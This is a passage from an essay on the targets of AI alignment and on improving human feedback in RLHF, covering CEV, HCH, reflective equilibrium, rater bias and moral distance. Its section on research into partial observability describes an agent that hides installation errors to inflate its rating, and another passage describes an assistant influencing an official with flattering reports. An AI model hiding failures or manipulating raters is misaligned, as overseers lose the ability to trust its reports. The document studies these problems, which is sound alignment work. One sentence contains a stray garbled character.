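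Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* states the general idea more simply, defining the utility U(w) of a possible world w as how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection. In Christiano's version, the output is just a number. The simulated people can examine what the AI does, or even simulate it, and return a higher number if they approve. They could, for instance, reward the AI for replacing itself with a safer system.

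An AI could reason about the simulation's probable output without running it. The blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to "the number of primes less than 2^(2^100)", which picks out one number even though computing it exactly would be very difficult. For instance, people can predict that the simulated person would disapprove of torture, so an AI that reasons as well as they do should be able to predict it too.

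A commenter in the forum discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* raises a good objection to this. Suppose the definition contained only a cryptographic hash of the brain scan, a short code that identifies the data but can't in practice be turned back into it. The definition would still pick out the same person and the same disapproval of torture, but an AI that knew only the definition couldn't discover either. The AI therefore needs a way to learn about the person as well as a precise definition. Christiano hoped it could learn by observing people or asking them questions.

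Much of the discussion concerns the starting person. One commenter points out that a village fool would fail at the task, and asks how anyone could know that a reasonably intelligent person would succeed. Another thinks that someone kidnapped, locked in a box and told to spend the rest of their life on a moral question might give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replies that a person with unlimited computing power would probably first make very pleasant surroundings, then create a community of simulated copies of themselves or other people to work with.

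This reply raises further problems. The first person would have to organise a whole society while keeping their own values from drifting. Someone who can create any companions or pleasures they like may put off the work indefinitely. Small early decisions about the environment could greatly affect later ones. Christiano himself mentions that a person who realised they were in a hypothetical situation might change their views about the moral importance of hypothetical people.

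*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the scheme leaves the whole problem to simulated people without explaining how they should extrapolate anyone's values. That would be reasonable if the starting person could be trusted. But the scheme depends unusually heavily on that trust because it starts with one person, whereas CEV starts with everybody. Starting with Ruth might produce a different utility function from starting with a parent abroad, even after centuries of honest thought.

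### HCH

In the later post *Humans Consulting HCH* (2016), Christiano imagines a person with a machine that answers questions exactly as that person would if they had the same machine. In this arrangement, no copy of the person has to think for centuries. The name HCH is recursive, since its final H stands for HCH.

If H is the person and q is a question, the definition is:

HCH(q) = the answer H gives to q when H can put other questions to HCH

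One can avoid an endless chain of consultation by building up the process in levels. At level 0, H answers alone. At each higher level, H can consult copies of H working one level below.

Suppose H has an hour, the figures for the relief case and the fund's founding documents. The question is which option the assistant should recommend. With two levels of help, the work might go like this:

- H asks one copy how the likely results compare. This copy asks two others for B's average effect and its risks. They answer that B prevents two deaths on average, with a 12% chance of preventing none and a 61% chance of preventing at least two. The copy reports that B will probably save more lives than A, but could save none.
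- H asks another copy whether the town owes more to its own children. This copy asks someone to check what donors were told, and asks someone else what would happen if every town helped only its own. The answers are that donors were promised help for "children in need", with no place named, and that the poorest towns could then save hardly anyone. The copy reports that local ties count for something, but not for an extra life.
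- H reads both reports and recommends B.

Anyone competent could do the arithmetic, but the judgement about local ties is H's own, and a different H might have reported that a town's first duty is to its residents. Copies of the same H would probably share the same view, so consulting more of them wouldn't expose it as a bias. HCH therefore assumes that H can divide hard questions into manageable ones, recognise good answers, and make sound moral judgements within an hour. It gives H's values less time to drift than the 2012 scheme does, but no single copy considers the whole problem in detail.

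### Values that change along the way

All of these methods change the person whose judgement they use. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that if a person's preferences change, it becomes unclear what it means to align a system with that person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll et al., 2024) examines this problem by extending the standard model of an AI that takes a series of actions for reward. In the extended model, the person's standard for judging outcomes can change over time, including in response to the AI's actions.

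An example with invented ratings shows why this matters. The town's official rates a local relief programme 6 out of 10 this year. If the assistant leaves her opinions alone, she will learn about the programme's failures and rate it 4 next year. If the assistant sends her a stream of flattering reports, she will rate it 10. The programme is equally good or bad in either case. The two-year total depends on which version of her does the rating:

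| Whose judgement counts | Total if left alone | Total if influenced |
|---|---|---|
| The official at the time, each year | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 10 = 16 |
| The official as she is at the end | 4 + 4 = 8 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| The official as she is at the start | 6 + 6 = 12 | 6 + 6 = 12 |
| The official as she would have been without the influence | 6 + 4 = 10 | 6 + 4 = 10 |

A system trained to maximise either of the top two totals gains by sending the flattering reports. Using her judgement at the start removes this incentive but ignores what she would have learned. Using the judgement she would have had without the influence seems to solve both problems, but nobody can observe that judgement once the reports have gone out, and other people may have manipulated her anyway.

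Carroll and co-authors also consider giving authority to a privileged version of the person, possibly an extrapolated one, but this only moves the problem to choosing the version. Another approach is to act only when every version of the person would prefer the result to no action. That prevents a lot of manipulation, but it can also block useful help, such as advice that the official would resist now and be grateful for later. A third approach is to train the system to care only about the immediate rating, so that it has no reason to influence later ones. Such a system could still change people by accident, and it couldn't plan for benefits that take time.

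The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either risks unwanted influence or is too cautious. Extrapolation has the same problem. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* would have people consider more arguments, as long as the arguments "weren't hacking my brain". This condition is sensible, but applying it requires a way to tell learning from manipulation, which the official's ratings don't provide.

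### Wide reflective equilibrium

Reflective equilibrium is a more modest philosophical method for improving moral judgements that doesn't require simulated people. John Rawls introduced it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Norman Daniels later distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* (Brophy, 2025) proposes using the wide version to understand and improve the training of language models.

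The method first filters out judgements that people make in haste, under pressure or from self-interest. The next step is to look for agreement among the remaining judgements, general moral principles, and background theories about subjects such as psychology, society and fair procedure. The narrow version leaves out the background theories. When beliefs conflict, any of them may change, and the process continues until they support each other.

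For instance, Ruth judges that the town should save the local child, but she also accepts the principle that public money should go where it prevents the most deaths, and in the relief case the two conflict. She might consult a theory of local government according to which taxpayers fund a town partly so that it will protect them, and then limit her principle to money left over after the town has met its duties to residents. Or she might learn that the fund's donors never meant it for residents only, and give up her judgement about the child. Daniels required background theories to have support that is largely independent of the judgements they help to assess. If Ruth believed the theory of local government only because it favours the child, it would give her judgement no further support.

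Critics object that the method may just organise people's prejudices. Brophy answers that independent background theories can overturn even strong intuitions. A harder objection is that different people may reach different equilibria. Ruth could end with a consistent set of beliefs that includes local loyalty, while a parent abroad ends with an equally consistent set that excludes it. Brophy suggests comparing such sets as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how well they fit the facts and how simple they are. These standards would eliminate some views, but they seem poorly suited to this dispute. A rule that counts every child equally is simpler than one that makes an exception for neighbours, but simplicity alone is an odd reason to let a neighbour's child die.

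Brophy sees a partial resemblance to constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles and a model criticises and revises its own answers to fit them. Constitutional AI has no step for revising the principles in light of those answers. Suppose a model follows the principle about preventing the most deaths and recommends B, and careful reviewers firmly object. They could conclude that the model has misapplied the principle, or that the principle is wrong and should be rewritten. Brophy wants the training process to allow for the second conclusion. Companies can already revise their constitutions between models, so the main value of the proposal is its standard for those revisions, which should be based on considered judgements and outside evidence. Brophy also acknowledges that language models may lack genuine understanding. If so, the people running the process reach the equilibrium,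 and the model only learns its results.

### Does reflection improve judgement?

Each of these proposals assumes that people who think longer usually judge better. One way to test this is to look for judgements that change when nothing relevant has changed. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman asked people how to respond to a disease expected to kill 600. In one version, 72% chose to save 200 people for certain rather than take a one-third chance of saving all 600. Other participants chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die, and only 22% chose the certain deaths. The two versions describe the same outcomes, so good judges should answer them the same way.

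In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) investigated whether expertise protects people from such effects. They gave professional philosophers and a comparison group of other academics differently worded versions of the disease problem. They also varied the order of cases of the trolley problem, where someone can save several people from a runaway trolley by causing another person's death. To test the effect of reflection, they made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to consider different versions and descriptions of the case.

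Wording and order both substantially affected the philosophers' answers, and the effects were no smaller than among the other academics. The delay didn't reduce them. They were also no smaller among participants who already knew these problems, who said they had held a stable opinion beforehand, or who claimed expertise on those issues.

These order effects are fairly strong evidence against relying on a rater's opinion just because the rater has considered it. Someone may sincerely endorse a judgement that a different order of questions would have reversed. They are also a problem for HCH, because H has to word every sub-question, and the wording could introduce a framing effect at any level. The evidence against longer processes is weaker, because the participants thought alone and for a short time, while Yudkowsky's and Christiano's proposals allow for far more thought, new information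 and discussion with others. Still, many of these philosophers had spent years studying moral problems, and people often assume that such training would help.

### A floor beneath extrapolation

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, make a more basic objection to CEV, calling it "volitional all the way down". However much people learn and reflect, the standard of correctness is still what they would want. Kazeev and Phan would set a floor that no preference could override. The system's objective would be competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, and accuracy, honesty and lawfulness would limit how it may do so.

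They argue that each part of the floor can be tested without relying on approval. Developers can check factual claims against reality and a treatment plan against the patient's later health. To test honesty, developers can check whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness here means supporting predictable rules that apply to everyone, for instance by refusing to fabricate evidence or arrange bribes. The system doesn't have to treat every law as just.

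The floor differs most clearly from CEV over well-meant lies. A system that maximises patients' health might learn that exaggerating a drug's benefits makes them more likely to take it. If idealised humanity approved of such lies, CEV would permit them, but the floor would not. Kazeev and Phan point out that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, since nobody can work out what people would want "if they knew more" without getting facts right. They argue that the floor helps achieve almost any goal, so people with very different values have reason to accept it.

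Part of their case is that majorities often hold values that the floor rules out. In Iraq and Lebanon, for example, fewer than half of survey respondents said that accepting a bribe at work is never justifiable. This is a reason not to train on people's preferences as they are, but CEV doesn't do that either. They also report that 68% of Europeans agree that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to obtain certain public services, but this isn't evidence about values, because someone who agrees may hate the situation.

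Yudkowsky's 2004 paper contains an answer for defenders of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He criticised proposals to build a few great moral principles into an AI, because their designers never asked what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones. People care about hundreds of things, and a short list will omit most of them. Under extrapolation, the rules change if people would come to regret them. And if everyone who listened with an open mind would accept the case for honesty, extrapolated volition would include honesty anyway.

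Kazeev and Phan can reply that their list is only a floor that leaves room for other values, and that developers should publish it and let others challenge it. But somebody has to decide when a challenge succeeds. If the test is what informed people would accept after reflection, the proposal depends on extrapolation again. Kazeev and Phan come close to this test when they describe the floor as what people aspire to "when reflecting on the AI they would actually want to encounter". Their stronger argument is the practical one that developers can check a factual claim today, while nobody can check what humanity would want after growing up farther together.

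That is a good reason to include something like the floor in training, but it doesn't settle the choice between the three answers Ruth compared. An honest assistant can't hide the 12% chance that B saves nobody or invent a higher risk to the children abroad, but it can recommend either option without doing so. Kazeev and Phan treat disagreements over choices like this as legitimate differences in values, and would have the assistant present the range of reasonable views. That favours the answer that leaves the decision to the official. Ruth would choose that answer only if she were the person she wishes to be.

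## How training practice moves ratings towards the ideal

No real rater is an ideal observer, and few developers could give a rater a month to study one pair of answers. Researchers have therefore tried to improve one element of the standpoint at a time, such as the question asked, the rater's knowledge or the time for thought. Some methods change the conditions under which people rate. Others change only how the ratings are interpreted when training the reward model, which is cheaper but attributes to people judgements they never gave.

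### What raters are asked

In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) asked 1,002 American adults to judge conduct in a variant of the trolley problem about a runaway mine train. Depending on the condition, the story was about a repairman, a repair robot, a repair robot programmed by company engineers, or the engineers programming the robot. Participants' judgements of the repairman and the robot did not differ significantly. When the story mentioned the engineers, participants relied much more on moral rules, whether they were judging the robot or the engineers.

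A developer could therefore get different ratings for the relief case by asking "What should the company program the assistant to recommend?" rather than "What should the assistant recommend?" It is hard to guess which option the company wording would favour, because someone thinking in rules might hold either that a town must never abandon a resident or that it must treat every child alike when spending public money.

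It is also unclear which wording is closer to the ideal. Training on ratings is a way of designing a system, so mentioning designers is accurate, and Sobel's argument for informed judgement seems to support including them. But people already know that somebody programs robots. If a reminder of this changes their answer, it may be because the reminder gave them somebody to blame, which would look more like the framing effects that Tversky and Kahneman found. Chen and Xie leave open whether these different judgements can be reconciled.

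Developers can also ask raters for one overall verdict or for several separate ones. Ali, Zhao and colleagues, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany score a language model's responses on five qualities. Of the responses they rated as emotionally aware, participants also rated 20.8% as toxic and 33.5% as stereotypically biased. A rater who can only pick the better of two responses has to weigh such qualities privately. If raters score each quality separately, the developer does the weighing instead and can at least publish the weights.

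The answer format had a smaller effect. Ali and colleagues trained models on toxicity ratings and compared them with untrained versions. Training on five-point ratings lowered toxicity scores by 0.242, and by 0.198 when the researchers reduced the same ratings to agree or disagree. The two-option version dropped every neutral answer, so some of the difference may come from having less data.

### What raters can see

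The standard reward model assumes that raters know what the system did. This is often false for assistants that run commands or search the web, because much of their work happens out of sight. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) works out the consequences by replacing each option's true value in the Bradley-Terry formula with the value a rater would expect after seeing only part of what happened.

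One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide error messages from a rater who sees only a log. The version below uses invented values, and each attempt succeeds half the time. A rater who finds nothing in the log thinks there is a 20% chance that the agent hid a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance that it never tried, worth 0.

| What happens | What the log shows | True value | Value the rater expects |
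|---|---|---|---|
| The installation succeeds | A success message | 6 | 6 |
| It fails and the agent leaves the error visible | An error message | −4 | −4 |
| It fails and the agent hides the error | Nothing | −5 | −1 |

An agent that leaves errors visible earns (6 − 4)/2 = 1 on average, and the rater estimates this correctly. An agent that hides errors earns (6 − 5)/2 = 0.5 but appears to earn (6 − 1)/2 = 2.5, so training favours hiding. Training would stop favouring hiding only if the rater thought an empty log had more than an 80% chance of concealing a failure.

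Lang and colleagues describe two faults. In deceptive inflation, a system raises its apparent score by making raters overestimate its performance. In overjustification, it gives up real value to stop them underestimating its performance. They illustrate overjustification with a doctoral student who could report the week's work in 15 minutes but spends an entire hour's meeting with an adviser on it, leaving no time to plan. They prove that if what happened fully determines what raters see, a policy that is best by the raters' estimates but not in fact must show at least one of these faults. The proof doesn't assume that the system intends to deceive.

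A developer who knew what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small tests with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Standard training missed the best policy in all four tests, while training that took the beliefs into account found it in three. They attributed one of the three successes to luck, because the feedback in that test did not contain enough information to identify the best policy.

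Collecting more ratings may never supply this missing information. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent switched off error messages first, so the ratings can't show whether the rater minds. A reward model that gave a much higher reward for switching messages off before a success would fit every rating perfectly, and training with it would teach the agent to hide errors.

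Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, developed a more realistic account of what raters believe. People don't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of events, so Lang and Forré describe a belief as a list of features and how strongly the rater thinks each is present. The rater's score is found by multiplying each of these strengths by the value the rater places on that feature, then adding the results. Their example comes from an earlier experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew that the evaluators thought they had seen a grasp could treat their approval as approval of grasping, rather than of what the hand actually did.

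The same method could help separate ignorance from partiality, but only when a rater's beliefs vary enough. Suppose Ruth believes that all local relief programmes are well run and all distant ones are badly run. She gives every local programme 8 and every distant one 2.她 scores would be the same whether she cared only about good management or only about helping neighbours. Even a developer who knew her beliefs exactly couldn't tell which she cared about, and so couldn't predict whether she would change her rating of a distant programme after learning that it was well run. If she already believed that a few distant programmes were well run, her scores for those would show which she cared about.

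Lang and Forré prove that a developer can identify a rater's values from feedback when the rater's beliefs cover, in a mathematical sense, the combinations of features that can occur. They also show that the developer can use a broader model in place of an exact model of those beliefs, provided the broader one can represent every set of values and every pattern of feedback that the true beliefs allow. They suggest building it from the internal representations of large AI models. This is still a theoretical proposal, and nobody has a list of the features that real raters use.

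### What raters expect of the system

A rater may know everything about a case and still misjudge the system that will learn from the rating. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but if a rater rewards it and the trained car steers imperfectly, it may go over the edge.

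To test whether such expectations affect ratings, Dandekar and colleagues showed some participants a video of a simulated car driving well and others a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing. A control group saw neither. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. After quality checks, the analysis included 46 people from each group and only the answers they gave with extremely high confidence.

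People who had seen the crash preferred caution more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015), though the researchers classify the effect as small. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The study supports the claim that expectations can affect ratings, but it doesn't show how far ordinary raters' expectations are from the truth.

The researchers also simulated the consequences on a small grid with a goal and a cliff. The trained agent sometimes moved at random, and the simulated rater could be wrong about how often. When half the agent's moves could be random, it scored −7.36 with a rater who knew this and −8.45 with one who expected perfect play. Accurate expectations gave the best result at three of the four rates of random movement. At the fourth, 10%, the agent scored 3.11 with a rater who expected perfect play and 1.47 with an accurate one.

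This complicates the idea that better ratings come from judges who know the best action. Just as Railton's ideal adviser considers what would suit the actual person, a rater has to ask which lesson would suit the actual system. For the relief budget, an expert might prefer an answer that estimates the number of deaths from sparse data, because a careful analyst could do so well. But if the assistant tends to invent figures when data are sparse, rewarding that answer could make its advice worse.

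Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limits, or regularly showing them videos of what the current version does. They warn that a company could steer ratings by leaving failures out of these videos. As a safeguard, they propose showing a representative sample of the system's behaviour. This is a good rule, but raters would have to trust the company to follow it, since they can't see the clips it left out.

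### Time and help to reflect

Giving people more time to think is expensive, and the delay in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study of philosophers did not remove the effects of wording and order. An alternative is to give them help as well as time. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a chat system that questions people about their own judgements. It works in four steps:

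1. The user names a value, such as respect, and explains in a few sentences whether an agent acted respectfully in several varied examples.
2. A language model guesses which features the user relied on and suggests others to consider.
3. The user responds, and may go back and explain the examples again.
4. The system asks about further examples that it finds hard to classify, then uses the whole conversation to predict the user's verdict on new ones.

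*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025), a later paper on the same studies, gives the formula for choosing those further examples. The system's uncertainty about an example is 1 − |p − q|, where p and q are the probabilities it assigns to "respectful" and "disrespectful". Probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 give an uncertainty of 0.9, so the example is worth asking about, while 0.99 and 0.01 give only 0.02.

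In the first study, 21 people judged whether an agent picking apples on a grid respected its neighbours' orchards. The conversations took 16 minutes on average. Participants relied on 12 different features, such as whether the agent stayed in its own orchard or picked up its neighbours' litter, and only one pair of participants used the same set. The system predicted their later labels with 68% balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 50%. A version without the reflective part of the conversation reached 59%. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The full system reached 65%, and the version without reflection reached 53%.

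These gains don't show that reflection improved anyone's judgement. Participants gave the test labels after the conversation, so the comparison version had to predict the verdicts of people who might since have changed their minds. The reflective version also had more of the participants' own words. Blair and colleagues found an improvement in the second study even though most of its participants had fairly fixed views, and they concluded that reflection also helps people to communicate views they already hold. Clearer communication is valuable to a developer, but it doesn't bring a rating closer to an ideal one.

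Reflection did change some participants' judgements. Several said that the system's suggestions had led them to think about respect in ways they hadn't considered, as a good friend might in conversation. But the language model chose which features to suggest, and if it had suggested efficiency rather than litter, some people might have ended up with a different idea of respect. Similarly, a system that asked Ruth whether she had considered the families abroad could move her towards B, while one that asked what neighbours owe each other could confirm her choice of A. She might sincerely endorse either result. Carroll and co-authors' problem of telling learning from influence therefore arises within a 16-minute chat.

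The second study also shows when personal models are unnecessary. Participants agreed more about the car than about respect. On the car task, a simple model trained on everyone's labels had far more examples to learn from and reached 77%, compared with 65% from individual conversations. But on the apple task, the pooled model did no better than guessing, despite having 630 labels.

### Discounting biased answers

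A developer can also leave people's answers as they are and give less weight to those that seem mistaken. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do this with a rationality parameter, β, which describes how reliably a choice follows the underlying scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(r_A − r_B))

This β is separate from the one that set the strength of training in the relief example. With β = 1, the formula is the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, and a rater picks an option with a 2-point lead 88% of the time. With β = 0.2, the figure falls to 60%, and with β = 0 the choice is random. Developers usually use one β for all raters and questions, which treats every error as random noise of the same size. Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own β.

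Each label's penalty in fitting becomes ln(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is again the chosen answer's lead over the rejected one. The label's pull on d is the rate at which this penalty falls as d rises, β/(1 + e^(βd)). When the two scores are equal, d is 0 and the pull is β/2, so a label with β = 1 has a pull of 0.5 and one with β = 0.2 has a pull of 0.1.

Horter and colleagues illustrate bias with a problem by Tversky and Kahneman. People read that Linda is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. Most judge it more likely that she is a bank teller active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Suppose three raters make this mistake and one doesn't. With β = 1 for everyone, the correct answer ends up 1.10 points behind the wrong one (ln(1/3) = −1.10). If the three mistaken labels get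 β = 0.2, their combined pull at equal scores is 0.3, against 0.5 for the correct label, and the correct answer ends up about 0.74 points ahead.

β isn't quite a simple weight, because its effect depends on the scores the reward model has already learned. Once the model favours the chosen answer by 5 points, a label with β = 1 has almost no pull on the scores (0.007), while one with β = 0.2 still has a pull of 0.054. The second label pulls harder because widening the gap still makes an unreliable rater's choice noticeably more likely. A low β therefore discounts a label most when the label contradicts the learned scores.

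To set each β, a language model estimates the probability D that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias. The method then computes β = σ(k(θ − D)), where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β falls around it. With invented settings of k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a D of 0.1 gives β = 0.98 and a D of 0.64 gives β = 0.20. Because D depends on the rater's answer as well as the question, someone who gets the Linda problem right keeps nearly full weight, even though the question misleads most people.

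The main test used about 29,000 questions covering 29 biases. The labels were simulated, with the researchers marking the biased answer as preferred more often than the correct one or, in one comparison, equally often. They then trained a language model on these labels and counted its correct answers:

| Biased labels for each correct label | Correct answers with β = 1 for all labels | Correct answers with a separate β for each label |
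|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

Before any of this training, the model answered correctly 42.4% of the time, so the method extracted something useful even from data in which most labels were wrong. It worked only where the judging model could recognise the bias. The 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy each improved by more than 80 percentage points, while the four it detected at close to chance improved by at most 1 point.

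In this method, several people decide what counts as a bias. The creators of the test questions supplied correct answers or a measure of bias, and Horter and colleagues used these to choose k and θ. They also checked the judge on 20 marked examples of each bias and reversed its verdicts where it systematically picked the wrong answer. They left out stereotyping, which they class as a social rather than a cognitive bias. All of this is reasonable for the Linda problem, where the laws of probability determine the correct answer.

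In the relief case, nothing similar settles whether a preference for A is a mistake. Horter and colleagues list insensitivity to numbers among the biases that distort ratings, and a judge might see it in townspeople who choose one child over a larger expected number. Seventy percent of the town's raters preferred A. If the judge gave their labels β = 0.2 and everyone else's β = 1, A would have a pull of 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 at equal scores and B would have 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The reward model would then rank B first, against the wishes of a large majority. The same would happen with any β below 0.43 for the majority.

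Horter and colleagues acknowledge the danger: "We run the risk of paternalism when we allow an LLM to determine truth". They reply that they reinterpret answers only in situations where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence works when an experiment has a correct answer or when two wordings describe the same outcomes. It doesn't cover loyalty to a neighbour, which experiments can measure but can't show to be irrational. A developer could limit the method to factual and logical errors, but the judge would then have to tell whether a rater who chose A misunderstood the risks or cares more about the local child.

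### Choosing and combining raters

None of these methods determines who should give the ratings. Ali and colleagues recruited participants who differed in gender, politics, age and ethnicity, and had them rate responses from the same pool, all about gender. Men rated the responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants 44% more than White participants.

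The researchers then trained separate versions of seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Models trained on women's ratings scored about 3.5 percentage points lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', with a similar gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings. Groups that gave lower marks for emotional awareness may have taught the models a stricter standard.

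The study shows that the choice of rater group affects the system, but not which effects are improvements, so it doesn't establish that women, liberals or White people are better raters. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, and its scoring of emotional awareness may match some groups' views more closely than others'. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but the experts also judge from a particular standpoint.

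Group membership is also a poor guide to a person's standpoint. Agreement about toxicity within the groups ranged from 0.33 to 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Women disagreed with each other as much as men did. In the relief case, recruiting equal numbers from the town and from abroad would balance the pool by place, but some townspeople would still choose B, and two people from the same street could choose A for opposite reasons.

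The way developers combined ratings mattered more than the group. Ali and colleagues compared five ways of handling disagreement among raters of the same response:

| Treatment of disagreement | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Use one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only responses on which all agree | 0.039 |

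Keeping every rating might succeed partly because it gives training more examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because averaging did nearly as well even though it leaves only one rating per response, as majority voting does. Unlike a majority label, an average preserves some information about the minority's view. These results are good evidence against replacing split votes with the majority's choice when the aim is to reduce toxicity. They are weaker evidence about fairness, since a fall in toxicity doesn't show that the minority got more of what it wanted.

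### Models as imagined judges

Several of these methods use language models as judges, to predict one person's verdict, look for bias or score the finished system. Constitutional AI also uses a model as a judge. Ali and colleagues criticise it for bypassing human disagreement, because the developers fix the written principles in advance. Written principles at least make the chosen standpoint visible, while the standpoint of a pool of raters may not be recorded anywhere.

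The wording of the principle determines which judge the model has to simulate. For the relief case, a developer could ask for the answer that an informed person with no ties to either place would approve of, which is close to Firth's ideal observer. The developer could instead ask for the answer the official would want after learning all the facts. That judge is her ideal adviser, who might keep her loyalty to the town. The developer could also tell the model to answer as the company's own policy team would, which is Coyne's extension model with a machine in the rater's place. These principles could lead to different recommendations from the same figures.

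A model that follows such a principle still has to work out what the imagined judge would think, and its training data will influence the answer. Blair and colleagues checked their system's predictions against labels from the people it was meant to represent and found many errors. A developer could run the same check on a model that imitates the policy team. No such labels exist for an ideal observer, so the developer would have to rely on human judgements of how well the model imitated one.

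## What proximity to the people affected does to judgement

A developer who wants better ratings could recruit raters who are close to the people an answer affects, because they know the situation, or exclude them, because they have a stake in it. The better policy depends on how closeness affects judgement, and raters can be close to people in at least five ways. Suppose an assistant gives advice on rescue work after a river floods a village.

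| Kind of proximity | A near rater | What often comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Lives two streets from the flood | Sees the damage and can help in person |
| Time | Rates the advice the day after the flood | Remembers details and can still affect the outcome |
| Social ties | Has a sister in the village | Cares more about her and knows what she needs |
| Personal involvement | Has to open the floodgate | Feels responsible and may face blame |
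| Shared experience | Lost a home in an earlier flood | Knows what the loss is like and may have adapted to it |

A villager may be near the flood in all five ways, so a study that compared villagers with foreigners would vary all five at once and couldn't show which of them explained a disagreement.

Nearness of any kind can give a rater information, such as which bridge is still standing, and it can also change how much weight the rater gives to facts everyone knows. To tell these effects apart, a researcher can give distant raters everything the near ones know. If the groups then agree, nearness supplied information. If they still disagree, it probably changed the weights, unless the near raters know something that nobody can put into words. Under Coyne's evidence model, better information is a reason to trust near raters more, but different weights are a reason only if someone can show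 that the near raters' weights are right.

### Distance in space

In "Famine, Affluence, and Morality" (1972), the philosopher Peter Singer argued that physical distance makes no moral difference to the duty to help. His main premise is that if people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to prevent it. Someone who passes a shallow pond where a child is drowning should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The premise doesn't mention distance, so it applies equally to a starving stranger on another continent whom a donation would save.

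Singer allowed that distance could matter indirectly, because people can often judge better what a neighbour needs and make sure that help arrives. That would be a reason to help those nearby first, but he thought that modern communications and expert aid workers had largely removed this advantage. He did not think that nearness itself made one person's life count for more than another's.

In "Does Distance Matter Morally to the Duty to Rescue?" (2000), Frances Kamm objected to comparing the pond with the famine because they differ in much more than distance. The pond has one victim and one possible rescuer, while a famine has many of both. Kamm therefore constructed pairs of cases meant to differ only in distance. In one pair, a traveller in a foreign country is the only person who knows that children are drowning, and can save one of them by putting $500 into a machine that triggers a rescue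 device. The children are in a pond beside the traveller in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other.

Kamm thinks the traveller has a stronger duty when the children are near, though she doesn't conclude that distant strangers have no claim to help. Roughly, she argues that people may give extra weight to their own lives and projects, and that this permission brings a special responsibility for what happens around them. Nearness would then affect how much weight the traveller should give the children's need, since the traveller knows the same facts in both versions. The argument depends heavily on readers sharing her reaction to the cases. Someone who follows Singer could accept that the reaction is common and still regard it as a habit left over from a time when people could help only those nearby.

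In *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation*, Nagel and Waldmann (2013) pointed out that a nearby victim usually also belongs to the helper's group, comes to the helper's attention more directly and is easier to help effectively. They separated distance from these factors in five experiments and found that distance alone made no difference to how strongly people thought someone was obliged to help. They supported this with Bayesian statistics, which can provide evidence that an effect is absent, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one.

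A study by Jay Musen, which Joshua Greene describes in *Moral Tribes* (2013), seems to show that physical distance itself weakens people's sense of obligation to help, contrary to Nagel and Waldmann's findings. Some participants imagined being on holiday in a country that a typhoon had just struck, and 68% said they had an obligation to help. Others imagined that a friend was there and was showing them the scene by live video, and 34% said so. The video keeps the information roughly equal, but the holidaymaker is also a guest in the country and is personally caught up in the disaster. Nagel and Waldmann's experiments are better evidence about distance itself because they separated it from more of the factors that usually accompany it.

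This suggests that physical distance matters very little for paid raters, who usually read the same text wherever they live. Recruiting half the raters from another country mainly changes what they know and which groups they belong to, so any effect should come from those differences.

### Harsher or milder from afar

Many psychologists have studied distance through construal level theory. Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, who developed it, hold that people think about distant things more abstractly. The distance can be in time, in space, between people, or in how likely something is. A year before a friend's wedding, someone might think about celebrating the couple's love, but the day before, they might think about what to wear.

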